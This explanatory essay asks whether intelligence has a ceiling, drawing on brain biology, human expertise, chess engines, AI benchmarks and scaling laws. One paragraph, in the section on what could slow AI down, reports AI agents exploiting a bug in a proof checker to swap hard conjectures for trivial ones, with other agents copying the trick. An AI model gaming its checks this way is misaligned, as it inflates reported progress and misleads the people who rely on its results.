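In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. *Speed superintelligence*, Pablo's reference entry on Bostrom's terms, defines a speed superintelligence as a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. *Quality superintelligence*, by Pablo and Leo, defines a quality superintelligence as one that is at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary for a reading group on the book, describes the third form, a collective superintelligence, as made up of many smaller minds. It also says that a quality superintelligence could do tasks that people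 can't do in practice.

Speed alone could make a huge difference. The summary gives Bostrom's figure that electronic components can be ten million times as fast as neurons. If thought sped up by the same factor, a machine could do in one second what would take a person 116 days without sleep. (*Are Human Brains Universal?* warns that the speed of the parts probably doesn't translate directly into speed of thought.)

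But we wouldn't expect a chimpanzee to discover quantum theory even if its brain ran a million times faster. This is why Bostrom explains quality superintelligence by comparing people with other animals. Deutsch answers that the threshold separates humans from chimpanzees but wouldn't separate machines from humans. If his argument from universality works, this is a good answer, because no step above us would resemble the step from chimpanzees to us.

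Bostrom also compares people who have a particular mental ability with people who lack it, which is harder for Deutsch to answer. Some people of normal intelligence can't recognise a simple tune. They could identify one by measuring the pitch of each note and looking it up in a book of songs, but everyone else recognises it by ear. By Deutsch's standard both groups are universal explainers. Our brains also have dedicated machinery for seeing, and the reading group's summary suggests that digital minds could have something similar for subjects where people have to reason slowly. Such a mind might notice a mistake in a long proof as easily as we notice that a picture is upside down.

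If we needed millions of years to find the same mistake, people who depended on the proof would find it hard to see why it mattered whether this mind differed from ours in kind or only in amount. We could still say that it differed only in amount, since we could find the mistake eventually.

Deutsch's supporters sometimes define human understanding even more broadly. According to Fourmilab, people can in principle explain everything, either by guessing and criticising or by building the necessary tools, which might include descendants far more intelligent than we are. Bostrom similarly says that each form of superintelligence could build the others, so all three have the same *indirect reach* even though they can't all do the same things directly.

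The claim is much weaker, though, if we count what our descendants understand as something we can understand. By that standard, the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees could understand quantum theory, because some of its descendants do.

### What would count as a second threshold?

To find out whether a machine differed from us in kind, we would have to separate the quality of its thinking from its speed. We could choose a type of problem that the machine solves in an hour and give some teams of people a day, others a month and others several years, with notes and ordinary computers. If the teams with more time kept doing better, the machine might only be faster. If their results levelled off far below the machine's, that would be some evidence of a difference in kind, although a team with a new idea might still catch up later.

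Teaching would provide another test. It took Newton and Leibniz to invent calculus, but students now learn it in a year or two. If a machine patiently explained its discoveries and the ablest people still couldn't follow them, we would be in something like the chimpanzee's position. Nobody could read a proof with a trillion lines, even if each line were easy, but failing to understand a short explanation would be stronger evidence of a difference in kind.

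We could also look for a change in how knowledge accumulates, which is what made language special in Cannell's account. Doubling the number of scientists working on a subject doesn't double what each of them knows, because they can't read everything or pass on all their skills. If machines could merge their memories completely, doubling their number would double the experience each one had, at least where they had been doing different things. Measuring such a gain would support the readers who thought merging minds would be a new transition.

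A second threshold might not apply to every ability at once. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) criticises the idea that AI progresses along a single line from narrow systems to human level and then to superintelligence, and discusses systems that are superhuman at some things and far worse than people at others. For example, a machine might pass the teaching test in mathematics but be worse than a child at something else.

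It might also be hard to recognise a second threshold from below, since a chimpanzee can't tell us what it is missing. A supporter of Deutsch could respond to any failure by saying that people just needed more time. That would be a fair reply if the supporter had said beforehand how much time would be enough. If no failure could count against the claim, the claim would be compatible with machines that surpass us by any margin.

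## Is the human brain close to a limit?

An adult's brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of its energy at rest. A newborn's brain uses about 65 per cent. These figures come from Douglas Fox's 2011 Scientific American article on whether human intelligence is near a biological limit. More neurons, faster signals or more tightly packed cells might improve a brain, but each change has a drawback.

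### Bigger brains need more wiring

A cow's brain is more than 100 times as large as a mouse's, but cows are no cleverer than mice. Larger bodies give brains more routine work, such as monitoring more skin and controlling more muscle. Among mammals, brain mass rises roughly with the ¾ power of body mass, so a muskrat, which is 16 times as large as a mouse, has a brain about 8 times as large. Human brains are 7.5 times as large as this rule predicts, compared with 5.3 times for bottlenose dolphins and 0.5 times for oxen.

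Extra neurons also need connections. Giving every pair of people a direct phone line takes 45 lines for 10 people, but 499,500 for 1,000. Brains can't add connections that fast as they grow, so larger ones have more specialised areas, with dense connections inside each area and few long ones between them. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi argues that this specialisation is mostly a way of coping with size, though scientists long saw it as a sign of intelligence.

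Signals also take longer to cross a larger brain, more than 100 times as long in an elephant as in a honeybee. Axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's signals, are faster when they are thicker, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and makes it only about 40 per cent faster. By that rule, doubling the speed takes four times the width, four times the energy and 16 times the space. Larger brains have thicker axons, but not thick enough to make up for the extra distance, and wiring fills a larger share of their volume.

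Primates have partly escaped this problem. In most mammals, larger brains have larger neurons, but Jon Kaas and his colleagues found in 2007 that most neurons in the primate cortex (the brain's outer layer) stay nearly the same size as brains get larger. An owl monkey's brain has twice the mass of a marmoset's and roughly twice as many neurons. In rodents, doubling brain mass adds only 60 per cent more neurons. Fox says that the human brain has 100 billion neurons and weighs 1.4 kilograms, and that a rodent brain with as many neurons would weigh 45 kilograms. Someone who had studied only rodents might have concluded that no animal of our size could have a brain like ours.

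### Why axons can't get much thinner

Thinner axons would let neurons sit closer together. But neurons produce their signals with ion channels, tiny valves in the cell's surface, and heat makes these valves open and close at random. Stiffer valves would be more reliable but would take more energy to open. Neurons instead rely on large numbers of loose valves, whose errors mostly cancel out. If each valve is open half the time, the number open typically varies by about 10 per cent with 100 valves and about 1 per cent with 10,000.

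A thin axon has room for only a few valves, and if it is thin enough, one valve opening by accident can set off a false signal. Such fine axons are hard to record from, so Faisal and Laughlin (2002) used a computer simulation to look for the limit in *Channel noise limits the minimum diameter of axons*. *Axon size matters*, a report on their later work with John White, describes how false signals in both rats and squid increase exponentially as axons get thinner. Laughlin told Fox that axons become "impossibly noisy" at a width of about 150 to 200 nanometres. The brain's thinnest axons probably already produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100.

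The exact limit is uncertain. *Axonal Noise as a Source of Synaptic Variability* cites Faisal and colleagues for a lower figure, 80 to 100 nanometres. Fine axons in the cortex average about 300 nanometres in diameter, less than four times the limit on either estimate. If they all shrank to 100 nanometres, they would take up a ninth of the space for the same length, but their signals would travel less than 60 per cent as fast.

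Later simulations mostly support this picture. In *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding*, model cells less than 2 micrometres across fired spontaneously about 30 times a second and seemed too small to hold the mitochondria needed to power their signals. *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons* finds that axons wider than 500 nanometres carry signals reliably. It also points out that ordinary experiments can't easily separate noise in axons from noise at synapses, so there is less direct evidence from living brains.

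Laughlin thinks the axons in the cortex are close to their physical limit, but he doubts that brains have a hard limit like the speed of light. He expects diminishing returns from further investment in the brain.

Another argument in the article is that honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals all have the same basic circuits for tasks such as vision and navigation. If the same design keeps evolving, there may be little room to improve it. That is reasonable for brains made of neurons, but evolution has been limited to the same parts for more than half a billion years, so we can't tell from this how good a design with different parts could be.

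### Why hasn't evolution made us cleverer?

Some improvements seem to need very little extra wiring. *Why Aren't We Smarter Already* (2011), by the psychologists Hills and Hertwig, mentions that a small molecular change in the hippocampus, a part of the brain, would improve memory. If a better memory has no drawbacks, it is odd that we haven't already evolved one.

*Why Aren't We Smarter Already* argues that more of a mental ability is often worse, and describes two kinds of evidence. First, when people take drugs to improve their thinking, their performance often rises with the dose and then falls. Second, improving one ability can have side effects on others. For example, a driver needs to concentrate to notice road signs, but one who concentrates only on the signs may miss a child stepping off the kerb. The Association for Psychological Science's piece of the same name compares this with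 height. It might be nice to be eight feet tall, but most hearts couldn't pump blood that high.

Genes may involve similar trade-offs. *Genomic trade-offs* discusses the idea that some changes that improved the human brain also contribute to autism and schizophrenia. The idea is modeled on the sickle cell gene, which protects people with one copy from malaria but causes a serious disease in people with two. Such a trade-off is much less certain for the brain. Even the sickle cell trade-off is avoidable, because drugs and mosquito nets can protect people from malaria without causing sickle cell disease.

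The neuroscientist Erik Hoel suggests that mental abilities are like sliders, most of which go down when another goes up. In reply, *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* points out that people who are good at one kind of thinking tend to be good at others. This is some evidence against strong trade-offs, but it doesn't rule them out. People with expensive houses also tend to have expensive cars, even though money spent on one can't be spent on the other. Similarly, some people might have healthier brains that do everything better, and still face trade-offs in how those brains develop.

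The upside-down U also suggests only that the amount of one chemical is about right for the brain as it is. A brain built differently could still work better. Similarly, a cake usually gets worse if we bake it at a higher temperature than the recipe says. That suggests the temperature is about right for this recipe, but there could still be a better recipe.

Some trade-offs may also no longer apply. A brain uses about 20 watts, or roughly 400 kilocalories a day, so doubling its tissue would require about 400 more. That extra need could kill an animal in a bad winter, but most people today could meet it with a few extra slices of bread. It is also unclear how much energy supply limits thinking in people now. *Mitochondrial Functions, Cognition, and the Evolution of Intelligence* defends the view that the cell's energy supply helps explain differences in intelligence, but in reply to critics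 it states that the size of the effect is unknown.

### Neurons in a skull, fed by a body

The biological limits are conditional bounds. They apply to a brain made of neurons, inside a skull small enough for birth, in an animal that has to find food. A machine would have limits of its own, but they would be in different places:

| Limit on a brain | What it depends on | What could differ in a machine |
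|---|---|---|
| Energy | Food and the body's other needs | A 20-megawatt supply would provide a million times a brain's power |
| Size | The skull and the birth canal | It could fill a building |
| Signal speed | The width and insulation of axons | Light in a cable travels about two million times as fast as signals in the fastest axons |
| Width of the wiring | Noise in ion channels | Electronic parts have noise too, but at smaller sizes |

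A signal in a fast axon takes about 1.5 milliseconds to travel 15 centimetres, roughly the length of a brain. In the same time, light in an optical cable travels 300 kilometres. So a machine could be much larger than a brain before signal delays became as serious a problem.

In 2011 Fox expected transistors to become unpredictable at about 10 nanometres, where a single atom of boron could change how they behave. But engineers who reach a limit like that can start again with a different technology, which evolution can't do. As with extra speed, a million times as much power wouldn't necessarily make a machine a million times as intelligent. The brain uses far more energy than Landauer's limit requires, if the usual estimates of its computing speed are roughly right.

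### How far do experts fall short?

If human experts already performed nearly as well as possible, it wouldn't matter much that machines can escape the brain's limits. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala looks at research on experts to see how far their performance could be surpassed. Sotala treats intelligence as the ability to learn from little data which actions will best achieve a goal.

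He reports that practice makes people expert only where they get good feedback. Weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants perform well, but stockbrokers, court judges and clinical psychologists don't. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether the forecast was right, while an intelligence analyst may never find out. Some of our failures may come from poor feedback rather than from our brains. A machine would have the same problem, unless it could find patterns in data that people can't use.

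Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournament gives a more direct measure. Volunteers estimated the probability of events such as a missile launch in North Korea. Scores could range from 0 (perfect) to 2, and someone who always said 50 per cent would get 0.5. In the first year, the best volunteers, whom Tetlock calls superforecasters, scored 0.25, the score you would get by always giving 65 per cent to what turned out to happen. The others scored 0.37, which corresponds to 57 per cent. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters had reached 0.07, which corresponds to about 81 per cent. Their forecasts 300 days ahead were also better than the others' forecasts 100 days ahead.

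Superforecasters had no special expertise in most of the subjects, but according to an unofficial report, they did about 30 per cent better than intelligence analysts who could read secret data. So it was possible to do much better than ordinary experts, at least in this field. It is harder to say how much better than superforecasters a mind could do. The accuracy of political forecasts falls towards chance for events three to five years away, and a better mind might not be able to predict those events much more accurately.

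Sotala thinks that considering more variables at once might improve predictions. When people imagine how a situation will develop, they can usually handle only about three causes and six steps, while computer models can include tens of thousands of variables. Even a few more variables might help. One professor predicted fairly well how Poland's economy would respond to market reforms by considering inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. Less skilled experts considered only inflation and unemployment, and mostly relied on their political views. This is only one example, though, and adding variables helps only if we know how they affect one another.

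He also asks whether extra ability stops being useful near the top of the human range. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed exceptionally able young people in the United States for decades. Here is how people within the most able 1 per cent compared:

| Group | Earned a doctorate | Tenure at a top-50 US university | Earned a patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| General population | 1% | Not given | 1% |
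| Lowest quarter of the top 1% | 20% | 0.4% | 3.8% |
| Highest quarter of the top 1% | 32% | 3% | 7.5% |

In a separate group of people with abilities found in about one person in 10,000, 19 per cent had earned patents. If extra ability had stopped mattering, we would expect these groups to do about equally well. Other advantages, such as parental encouragement, might explain some of the differences. University jobs are also competitive, so a small lead in ability could produce a large difference in success. But these results show no sign of a plateau at the top of the human range.

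Sotala expects sharply diminishing returns at some point, but sees no obvious reason why that point would be the level of intelligence our biology allows. The birth canal, for example, limits the size of our brains, but we can't infer from that limit how useful a larger brain would be.

### Are we barely intelligent enough for civilisation?

Some people think humans are about as unintelligent as a species can be and still build a civilisation. A reader argues this in a discussion of an essay by DragonGod, who instead thinks an average person may be closer in intelligence to the best possible mind than to a honeybee.

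The reader argues from timing that humans are not much more intelligent than they needed to be to build a civilisation. People today have about the same mental abilities as people 20,000 years ago. Earlier human species were slightly less intelligent for millions of years and never built a civilisation. Once our ancestors were intelligent enough, they built one almost immediately by evolution's standards, so they had no time to become much more intelligent. The reader compares us with the first amphibians that crawled onto a beach, which could barely manage on land but whose descendants became far better at it.

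Farming may not have begun "almost immediately" after humans became intelligent enough for it. The oldest known fossils of our species are about 300,000 years old, while farming is only about 12,000 years old. If early humans were already intelligent enough, something else must have held them back, and we might be well above the minimum intelligence needed. A defender can reply that their brains may not have worked like ours until much later. But farming began separately in the Middle East, China and Mexico within a few thousand years. A warmer, steadier climate after the ice age seems a more likely reason than a change in all these people's brains at about the same time.

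Lack of knowledge may also have been the main obstacle to civilisation. Like Cannell, *Limits to Learning* attributes our lead over other animals mainly to shared knowledge, drawing on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Romans were no less intelligent than we are, but they kept their awkward numerals for centuries and never invented our system with its zero. Arctic explorers starved in places where the Inuit knew how to live. On this view, civilisation began once people had accumulated enough knowledge, so its date is weak evidence of how intelligent each of them was.

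The essay goes too far when it says that individual humans and chimpanzees differ little or not at all in intelligence. As Sotala notes, animals don't reach human abilities even with intensive training. Learning quickly from a teacher is part of what most of us mean by intelligence, so this gap would count as a difference in intelligence even if animals lacked only our instinct to imitate.

If people are limited mainly by what they know, machines could be too. *Limits to Learning* asks whether you would prefer an IQ of 200 or immediate access to every research paper of the next fifty years. Many people would choose the papers. But a machine could start with nearly everything people have written, and a more intelligent machine would learn more from it.

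The argument from timing is also incomplete, even if its history is right. It implies that we are near the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation, but the maximum could be only slightly higher. The argument has to assume that it would be a strange coincidence for the two to be close together. That seems plausible, and the reader gives it some support with the example of the mathematician John von Neumann, who was far more able than most people and had no crippling social problems. So a human brain can be much better than average without an obvious drawback, though one person's example can't show how much further brains could go.

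### As smart as natural selection gets?

Miles makes the most ambitious case that we are already at the limit. He builds on the biologist John Maynard Smith, who listed eight major transitions in the history of life, the last of which was human language. Miles thinks natural selection kept animals' intelligence low until language arrived, and then stopped favouring greater intelligence. His evidence for the limit on animals includes the size of primate groups. Baboons live in groups of up to a couple of hundred, but chimpanzees, which are cleverer and so better at cheating, rarely live in groups of more than a hundred. He thinks human intelligence stopped rising because culture, not genes, now holds our groups together, so natural selection has nothing to act on.

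Miles concludes that the same thing would happen on any planet, so evolved aliens would have an average IQ of about 100. (Since IQ scores always average 100, he must mean that they would be about as intelligent as we are.) His account explains why so many clever animals have stopped at similar levels, and why people seem to be no cleverer than their ancestors 20,000 years ago.

The weak point is the claim that culture stops selection. According to *Limits to Learning*, culture has changed our bodies a great deal. Cooking led to smaller teeth and shorter guts, and the growth of language and technology favoured larger brains. *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis* reports that mental ability is still associated with better health, longer life and higher status. This makes it hard to believe that natural selection can no longer act on intelligence at all.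 It doesn't prove that evolution is making us cleverer, because evolution depends on how many children people have, and healthy, wealthy people don't always have more.

Even if selection for intelligence did stop, it needn't stop at the same level in every species. If another species had needed larger brains to hunt before it developed language, it might already have been more intelligent than us when its first civilisation began.

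Miles and the reader who thinks we are barely intelligent enough both think that our ancestors reached the level of intelligence needed for civilisation and then stayed there. Miles calls that level a ceiling on what natural selection can produce, while the reader treats it as the minimum that civilisation requires. It could easily be both, just as the first aeroplane that can carry a passenger might also be the best its inventor ever builds, yet be far from the best aeroplane possible.

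## Have AI systems levelled off as they improved?

AI systems aren't built from biological neurons, so their record gives separate evidence about whether intelligence has an upper limit. If intelligence levelled off at about the human level, we would expect machines to catch up with people and then stop improving.

Suppose a student takes a similar maths exam every month and scores 60, 80, 97, 98 and 98. The marks have levelled off, but we can't tell why from the marks alone. The exam may be too easy to measure any further improvement. The student may have mastered everything there is to learn, as people do with tic-tac-toe. Or the student may have stopped improving with plenty still to learn.

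### Checkers is finished

In 2007 the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues announced in *Checkers Is Solved* that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Checkers has about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> possible positions, but the proof had to examine only about 10<sup>14</sup> of them, because showing that a player can avoid losing requires just one good reply to each of the opponent's moves. The team worked out the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forward from the start of the game until it reached those positions.

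No future checkers program can do better than draw against a perfect opponent. It might beat more beginners by setting better traps, or use less electricity, but McGinn was right that nobody will ever be massively better at checkers than a very good player. Results have levelled off because programs can already play perfectly. We can't infer from this how well a computer could do at harder tasks.

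### Chess engines and the 3,500 mark

Chess programs kept improving after they overtook the best human players. They had taken about fifty years to go from beating the worst players to beating the best, according to Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, which draws on research by Katja Grace. The developers of one program, Stockfish, estimated that version 11, on an ordinary four-core computer, would be an even match for the world champion with a thousandth of the champion's thinking time, or about seven seconds to the champion's two hours.

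Howey says the top engines then improved more slowly as they neared a limit that their ratings would approach but never reach, "somewhere over 3,500" on the Elo rating scale. The best humans, he says, seem to be stuck at around 3,000.

The exact figure depends on who does the testing. Schüle (2026), in *CEGT*, rates Stockfish 18 at 3612 on one processor. CCRL (2026), another testing group, rates Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 in fast games on eight processors. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, reports a top rating of 4101 in Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces on the back row. Each list sets its own zero, so we can compare ratings within a list, but not between lists or directly with human ratings.

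Howey is right that the ratings bunch together at the top. In Schüle's list, Stockfish 18 was fourth, and the engine in 39th place was only 46 points behind it. Stockfish's expected score against that engine is about 57 per cent.

If the engines were close to the limit set by perfect play, their ratings would bunch together. Most experts believe, though nobody has proved, that chess is a draw with perfect play. If so, an engine that drew 19 out of 20 games against a perfect player and lost the other would be rated only about 17 points below it.

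Ratings can also bunch together when engines are far from perfect, because a player in a slightly worse position after a small mistake can usually still draw. An engine could therefore stop making hundreds of small mistakes without winning any more games.

### Why draws rose and then fell

If the best engines are running out of ways to beat one another, we would expect them to draw more and more often. This did happen for a while. The table gives Stockfish's results in some of the 100-game finals of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), from Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*:

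| Final ended | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Houdini | 17 | 75 | 8 |
| October 2019 | AllieStein | 14 | 81 | 5 |
| April 2023 | Leela Chess Zero | 20 | 64 | 16 |
| January 2025 | Leela Chess Zero | 35 | 47 | 18 |
| April 2026 | Reckless | 41 | 36 | 23 |

The organisers made the engines start from less balanced positions, in which one side already has an advantage. The engines themselves didn't get worse after 2019. My TCEC Experience's *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025) notes that in the final that ended in January 2025 the engines had almost no freedom to choose their openings. The engines play each opening twice, once from each side, so neither benefits from the advantage overall.

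The choice of openings can greatly affect how far apart two engines seem. Schröder's *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* reports 3,000 games between Stockfish 18 and Leela, of which 73 per cent were draws. Stockfish's score corresponds to a lead of about 5 rating points. In the TCEC final of September 2025, an earlier version of Stockfish beat Leela by 36 wins to 21, equivalent to a lead of about 50 points. The hardware and time limits also differed, so the openings may not explain the whole difference between the two results.

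Paired games also let us test whether an engine is perfect, because a perfect player can't lose a pair. If an opening is winning for White, a perfect player wins with White and so gets one point out of two even if it loses with Black. If the opening is a draw, a perfect player gets at least half a point from each game.

Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, won more than three times as many game pairs against Stockfish 18 as it lost. Both lost some pairs, so neither plays perfectly.

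The gains have not obviously been shrinking either. Stockfish 11 was 50 rating points stronger than the version before it. Version 16 gained up to 50 points on version 15, version 18 up to 46 on version 17, and version 19 up to 44 on version 18. These figures come from the developers, who usually test with unbalanced openings. Such openings magnify small differences, so we shouldn't expect version 19 to gain 44 points on an ordinary rating list.

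Stockfish's largest recent gain came from a change of design. In 2020, Stockfish 12 added a neural network to judge positions. Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, puts the improvement at about 130 Elo points. A forecast based on the versions without a network would have underestimated Stockfish's later strength.

So the slowdown Howey describes is partly a result of how people test engines. Chess does have a ceiling, but it comes from the rules of the game, and we may never know how close engines are to it. Genewein and colleagues point out that even a superintelligence couldn't play *provably* perfect chess.

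### When a test runs out

AI researchers usually measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems. Scores on a benchmark can level off even when ability rises steadily. Suppose the chance of solving a problem depends on the gap between the system's ability and the problem's difficulty, much as an expected score in chess depends on the gap between two ratings. Here is how a system might do on an easier test and a harder one:

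| Ability | Easier test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 50% |
| 9 | 99.99% | 95% |

Ability rises by the same amount from each row to the next. But someone would think progress had nearly stopped after the second row if they looked only at the easier test, or had suddenly sped up if they looked only at the harder one.

Researchers often choose test problems so that scores start low. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts. Its makers first tried every question on leading AI models and rejected any that a model could answer (University of Sydney, 2026). The low initial scores therefore partly reflected this selection.

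Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, have followed a pattern similar to the one in the table. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that the best score was about 5 per cent in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, scored 97.6 per cent. It then solved the only problem that no AI had yet solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

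These two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the first was on the original 50 problems and the second on a corrected set of 43. Epoch published the corrected set in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. But the corrections seem unlikely to account for most of such a large rise.

The next model can hardly improve on Astra's score, even if it is a far better mathematician, because that score is already close to the test's maximum. There is some evidence that ability has kept improving beyond what the test can measure. Genewein and colleagues mention a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from OpenAI's systems, many with proofs that a computer can check, and the attempts to refute the exponential time hypothesis. These are open problems, so nobody already knew the answers.

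ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out how to succeed in an unfamiliar interactive environment. Results depend on the harness, the software that connects the model to the test and manages its memory. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reports a best score of 0.5 per cent, by Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the same standard harness in September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9 per cent the same day on a different harness, with memory features that OpenAI designed.

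The gap between 62.7 and 99.9 per cent came from the software around the model, so a low score can reflect poor software as well as a weak model. People can solve all the environments, so a system that scores 100 per cent might be only as good as people or vastly better.

Mistakes in a test can also cap scores below full marks. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real software bugs. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes an audit of 138 problems, out of the test's 500, that models often failed. At least 59 per cent of them, or about 82, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions, so a system that always wrote correct code might have scored only around 84 per cent.

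### Measures that are harder to use up

Epoch's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks of different difficulty and has no maximum score. It works rather like a chess rating, with benchmarks in place of opponents. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* scores the leading model at 125.8 in March 2023 and 142.3 in December 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives Astra a score of 167.

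Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 or 15 points a year since 2024, and the last of these steps, 17 points in 13 months, is slightly faster. This rise is probably the best single piece of evidence that AI systems in general have not levelled off, because the index can keep rising after individual benchmarks saturate. But the index still depends on some benchmarks that the best models can't yet complete. A point on the index also isn't a natural unit of intelligence, so a straight line on this scale might be a curve on another.

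METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, instead measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5. A later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent, which is small compared with the sixtyfold increase between those two models.

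In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. It warned that it can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks. If METR recorded every better model as "16 hours", the graph would go flat, but only because the tasks were too short.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported that Claude now wrote over 90 per cent of the changes to the company's main body of code, according to *Alan's ASI indicators (first 50)*, which tracks announcements by AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) had given over 80 per cent for May. The company measures this share itself. Because the share can't go above 100 per cent, it will have to level off soon however capable Claude becomes.

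### The floor under prediction error

Some evidence for a limit seems to come from the mathematics of training. Companies first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large collection of text. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes and fitted this formula to their errors:

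error = 1.69 + 406.4 / N<sup>0.34</sup> + 410.7 / D<sup>0.28</sup>

N is the number of adjustable values in the model, called parameters, and D is the number of tokens it learns from. As both increase, the last two terms shrink towards zero, but the 1.69 stays. It represents the part of text that nobody could predict. If a stranger writes "My sister's name is", even a perfect predictor can only guess what comes next. An error of 1.69 is equivalent to guessing each token from about 5.4 equally likely options.

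Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built using these results, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula predicts an error of 1.94 for this model. Using ten times as many parameters and tokens, which takes about a hundred times as much computing, lowers the predicted error only to 1.81, so there appears to be hardly anything left to gain.

But small differences in this error add up, because the error is measured per token and the probabilities of successive tokens multiply. For a 1,000-token passage, the larger model would typically assign the actual text a probability about 10<sup>53</sup> times as high as Chinchilla would.

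Reaching the floor would also take extraordinary ability. A text might give a 300-digit number and then list its prime factors. The number determines its factors, so they aren't part of the unpredictable 1.69, but a model can predict them only if it can find them. The same is true of the last line of a difficult proof. To reach the floor, a model would have to solve every such problem in the text it was predicting.

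Even that wouldn't cap what the model could do. Nobody can predict a fair coin, but that doesn't limit how good someone can become at chess or chemistry. Prediction is also only part of the model's training. Developers reward models for succeeding at tasks too, and Genewein and colleagues say that this and other later stages of training have started to use as much computing as the prediction stage, or more.

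### What could still slow AI down

If a system has stopped improving, extra resources should have little effect. Genewein and colleagues report this on a small scale. When today's models get more and more computing time to answer a question, their performance plateaus fairly quickly. But each model has its own plateau, and the next model may do better with the same amount of time.

They also list seven things that could slow or stop progress from human-level AI to superintelligence, and what might counteract each one:

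| Obstacle | How it could slow progress | What could counteract it |
|---|---|---|
| Data wall | Developers run out of good new text | Simulations, learning by trial, text from AI systems |
| Cost and resources | Money, chips and power can't grow fast enough | Income from AI, greater efficiency |
| Limits of neural networks | Today's methods can't reach human-level AI | New methods |
| Harder research | The easy discoveries run out | AI systems that do research |
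| Abstraction barrier | Systems trained on human ideas can't form new ones | Large groups of AI systems, learning from raw data |
| Evaluation problem | Nobody can measure superhuman ability well or quickly enough | Tests that AI helps to make |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public opposition lead to restrictions | Competition between companies and countries |

They don't claim to know which of these will be serious. All seven depend on how people build, pay for or govern AI. A ban on training larger models, for example, would produce a plateau, but that plateau wouldn't be evidence of how intelligent a machine could be.

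Research has already become harder in some fields. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training more researchers takes years. If an AI system could do the same work, a company with enough computers could start 18 copies within hours. But the copies would still have to wait for experiments, so research might speed up by far less than 18 times.

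The evaluation problem could make progress look better than it is. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which AI agents had to prove difficult mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the program that checked the proofs, which let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Other agents copied the trick, although some tried to report it. A graph of problems solved would have gone up without the agents getting any better at mathematics.

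The most direct argument for a plateau near the human level is that a model that learns from human writing can recombine our ideas but can't invent fundamentally new ones. This limit is called the abstraction barrier. Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on the usual amount of text, but with no scientific knowledge from Newton onward. They think it very unlikely that the model could work out general relativity.

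That seems right, but no individual person in 1600 could have done so either. It took many people about three centuries of experiments and arguments. A fairer test would give the model instruments, colleagues and time, and nobody knows how well it would do. Even if each system stopped at the human level, large groups of fast copies might go beyond it. Genewein and colleagues doubt for this reason that AI will level off there.

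AI systems have passed people at some tasks without levelling off at the human level. Chess engines, for example, went straight past the world champion. It would have been odd if they had stopped there, because the best human player's skill isn't a natural stopping point. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, imagines a yard full of rocket cars of the same design, some much slower because they have broken parts. The most intelligent people may similarly be better copies of the same design. Grace uses this to argue that AI won't necessarily race through the human range. It also suggests that the top of the human range is only where one design works at its best, and a different design needn't stop there.

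### Slowing down and reaching a limit

The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and computing power. Such a slowdown could happen even if intelligence had no limit. Suppose each step in ability needs ten times as much computing power as the last. If the available computing power grows tenfold each year, ability rises by one step a year. If it only doubles each year, each step takes more than three years. Progress slows, but ability never reaches a ceiling as long as computing power keeps growing.

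One good reason to expect such a slowdown is that some ways of using more computing are cheap only at first. Suppose a company spends $100 million on teaching a model to predict text and $1 million on training it with rewards. Spending a hundred times as much on the reward training would roughly double the total, to $200 million. Another hundredfold increase would bring the total to $10.1 billion. A company that had made rapid progress by expanding this cheap part of training couldn't continue that way for long.

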